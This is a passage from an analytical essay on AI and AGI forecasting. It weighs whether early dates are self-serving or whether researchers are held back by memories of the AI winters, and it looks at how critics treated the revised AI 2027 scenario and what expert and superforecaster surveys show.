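A scientist who had hidden his real view might find it easier to say he had changed his mind than to admit hiding it. But Hinton and Bengio had little to fear from speaking openly before 2022, since both already had a Turing Award, and Hinton had predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within ten years. Their forecasts changed as quickly as one would expect if they had been hiding their real views, but both men pointed to new technical evidence. It is harder to tell whether their earlier dates came from internalised caution or an ordinary mistake. Hinton, at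 least, is unlikely to have absorbed his field's timidity, since he worked on neural networks through the slump, when few others believed in them.

### Who gains from an early date

Critics soon began to suspect that forecasts of imminent AGI were self-serving. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025) reported this suspicion among academics. Sam Altman had recently written that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, replied that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". He thought that even their warnings helped those investments pay off, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate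 makes everyone else depend on it.

The companies have this motive, since early dates help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. But people can profit from a forecast they sincerely believe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge University, suggested to Barfield that academics and company leaders differ because people optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies developing them. The article contains no reply from Altman or Amodei.

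*AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months. If they had been exaggerating to raise money, their forecasts should have been less accurate than other people's.

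That rule allows the leaders to be wrong by a factor of three, so meeting it is weak evidence that they didn't exaggerate. Todd also has a stake in the result, because many readers had accused him of repeating executives' hype in his March 2025 article on AGI, and he now answers that the article underestimated the rate of progress. But his evidence includes forecasts he got wrong. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and the score had reached 94% by September 2026.

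Some readers now give forecasters credit for committing to a prediction, even when they disagree with it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's prediction is unlikely to come true, but gives the company some credit for making predictions at all and asks for more precise ones.

Predicting an early date is safer for a forecaster when the prediction is vague. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich ended his list of nine predictions in October 2026 with "AGI 2027" and did not define AGI. Benaich is more accountable than most forecasters because he marks his own predictions every year. He counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But he will have trouble marking this one without a definition of AGI.

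### Advice to remember the winters

The older norm has survived alongside these new rewards. In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) advises researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that produced large language models, on how to speak to journalists. After a historical section called "Remembering AI Winters", Wilson argues that realistic expectations would do the field little harm compared with a sudden collapse in public interest.

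This is close to a written statement of the asymmetric penalty, although it describes a loss to the whole field rather than to one person. Wilson doubts that a single researcher's restraint will change public opinion, and so suggests talking about older successes such as spam filters, search engines and software that reads printed text. Doing so also benefits the researcher, and the examples show the public that research takes time to become useful.

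This advice covers only the risk of raising expectations too high, not the risk of setting them too low, though it doesn't require researchers to give a later date than they believe. Its examples of radical predictions come from an essay by Amodei about biology, economic development and world peace. A student who followed the advice would learn to be wary of such claims, but not how to tell whether they were true.

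Wilson's history only partly supports the advice. It follows the computer scientist James Hendler, who blamed the winter of the 1980s on earlier cuts in American government funding, on AI researchers who disowned their successful expert systems, and on cheaper hardware that upset the balance of power in research. Of these causes, only the funding cuts have much to do with broken promises, and the quotation that links the cuts to those promises comes from Lighthill's report on British AI.

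### How people treat failed forecasts now

In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027 and, in one ending, kills everyone by the mid-2030s. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The scenario quickly attracted attention, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

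*AI 2027* uses a year that its team still considered one of the most likely at publication, but not the middle of their range. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published.

When the AI 2027 forecasters later pushed their dates back, critics treated the revision as a defeat. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called for a wide rethink of economic and political decisions that he thought rested on speculation. He repeated his earlier charge that such work was "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry about it. The Hungarian news site Qubit joked in a headline that AI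 was not developing fast enough and the end of the world would have to wait (*Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét*, 2026).

AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that press reports of the revision contained substantial errors. One probable example is Qubit's statement that Kokotajlo thought AI would be able to develop itself in the early 2030s at the earliest. His median for the nearest milestone, an "automated coder", was then late 2029, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work. Forecasters who revise a bold forecast risk coverage of this kind, even when the revision is small and they had warned that the date was uncertain.

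Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported the later dates without mockery and credited the scenario with predicting the progress of AI agents in research and coding.

Ridicule did not make the authors cautious for long. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his median for the automated coder forward to mid-2028. In November they made a much bolder forecast, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi's long commentary on the change, quotes all of them as expecting AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, which an AI company would be unlikely to do as marketing.

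Zvi was impatient with forecasters for a different reason. He thought that many people who shortened their timelines after METR's report "should have made a lot of these updates months ago". At least among his readers, then, a forecaster can lose standing by updating too late. He also worried that some people were now overcorrecting.

Critics can disagree with a forecast without penalizing the forecasters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than AI 2027 projected. He still called the forecasters competent and honest, and said he did not blame them for building models before such data existed.

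People who were too sceptical have not suffered much either. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Todd, whose own forecasts had also been too slow, brought this up in October 2026, after OpenAI had claimed to have solved hundreds of open problems. Wiblin even gained from admitting that he had been too cautious. He had concluded early in 2026 that AI was in a slump, and when he changed his mind, Twyman praised him in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* for having "come clean".

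People jeered at Kokotajlo for moving his dates later and approved when Wiblin moved his earlier. It would be rash to infer a general rule from these two cases, because Kokotajlo's forecast had reached the White House and included human extinction. Its revision was bound to attract more hostile attention than a change of mind by Wiblin, a podcaster.

### What the expert panel shows

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) puts the same questions to people in different jobs, so the forecasts of its 339 experts can be compared by profession. If profit strongly affected forecasts, the industry group should expect the fastest progress. If academics were still afraid of hype, the computer scientists should expect slower progress than people outside universities.

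Murphy and colleagues found that the expert groups differed little. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The panel as a whole differed much more from the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029.

But the industry group is a poor test of commercial incentives, because only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. Employees of a leading company may have joined because they expected AGI soon, may have seen unreleased models, and may own shares that rise when other people expect AGI soon too. These influences might also offset one another, for example if employees with valuable shares see more of their systems' failures than outsiders do. Researchers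 would need to follow the same people before and after they changed jobs, and know what they had seen, to separate these influences.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey that raises the same problem. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment writer Klement notes that the survey's AI experts expected a bigger boost to economic growth than the other groups, and he suspects that this is partly "talking your own book", or promoting one's own investments. But 25 of those 52 experts worked in AI policy, not in industry. Klement also reports that the general public thought rapid progress more likely than superforecasters did, although most people have no AI company to promote.

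In 2025, superforecasters, who have no standing in AI to protect, expected slightly less progress than the experts on the same panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two groups' forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". Among people who answered in both 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 over nine months and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. A weaker norm against hype within AI research would not explain why the superforecasters' average rose more.

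The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

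The experts' median estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional. Multiplying it by 80%, their median probability that the condition holds, gives about a 40% chance overall. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). Since the experts' conditional probability rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, it would reach 62.5% in about 2057. This calculation is approximate because the medians may come from different people.

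Fear of embarrassment is a weak explanation for dates this late. By mid-2026 a panellist who expected AGI by 2030 could point to the heads of several leading companies who had said much the same. Ó hÉigeartaigh did tell Barfield that talk of superhuman AI still sets off an "immune reaction" in politicians and the public because it sounds like science fiction. But most panellists who gave late dates probably believed them. They may have doubted that current methods would be enough, as did more than three-quarters of the respondents to a survey that Barfield cites. They may also have allowed for the demanding definition and the time a majority of the panel would need to agree that a system had met it.

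Researchers' forecasts can also be far too late without the old penalty for bold predictions. In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a confidential survey that asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven. Mathematicians have yet to validate the proof, which may take years, but if it holds, the median forecast was almost 28 years too late. The researchers' caution may have become so habitual that two years of bold public forecasts did not change it. They may equally have misjudged how hard mathematics would be for AI, as researchers did in 2016 when they predicted that AI would not succeed in the Putnam contest until 2050.
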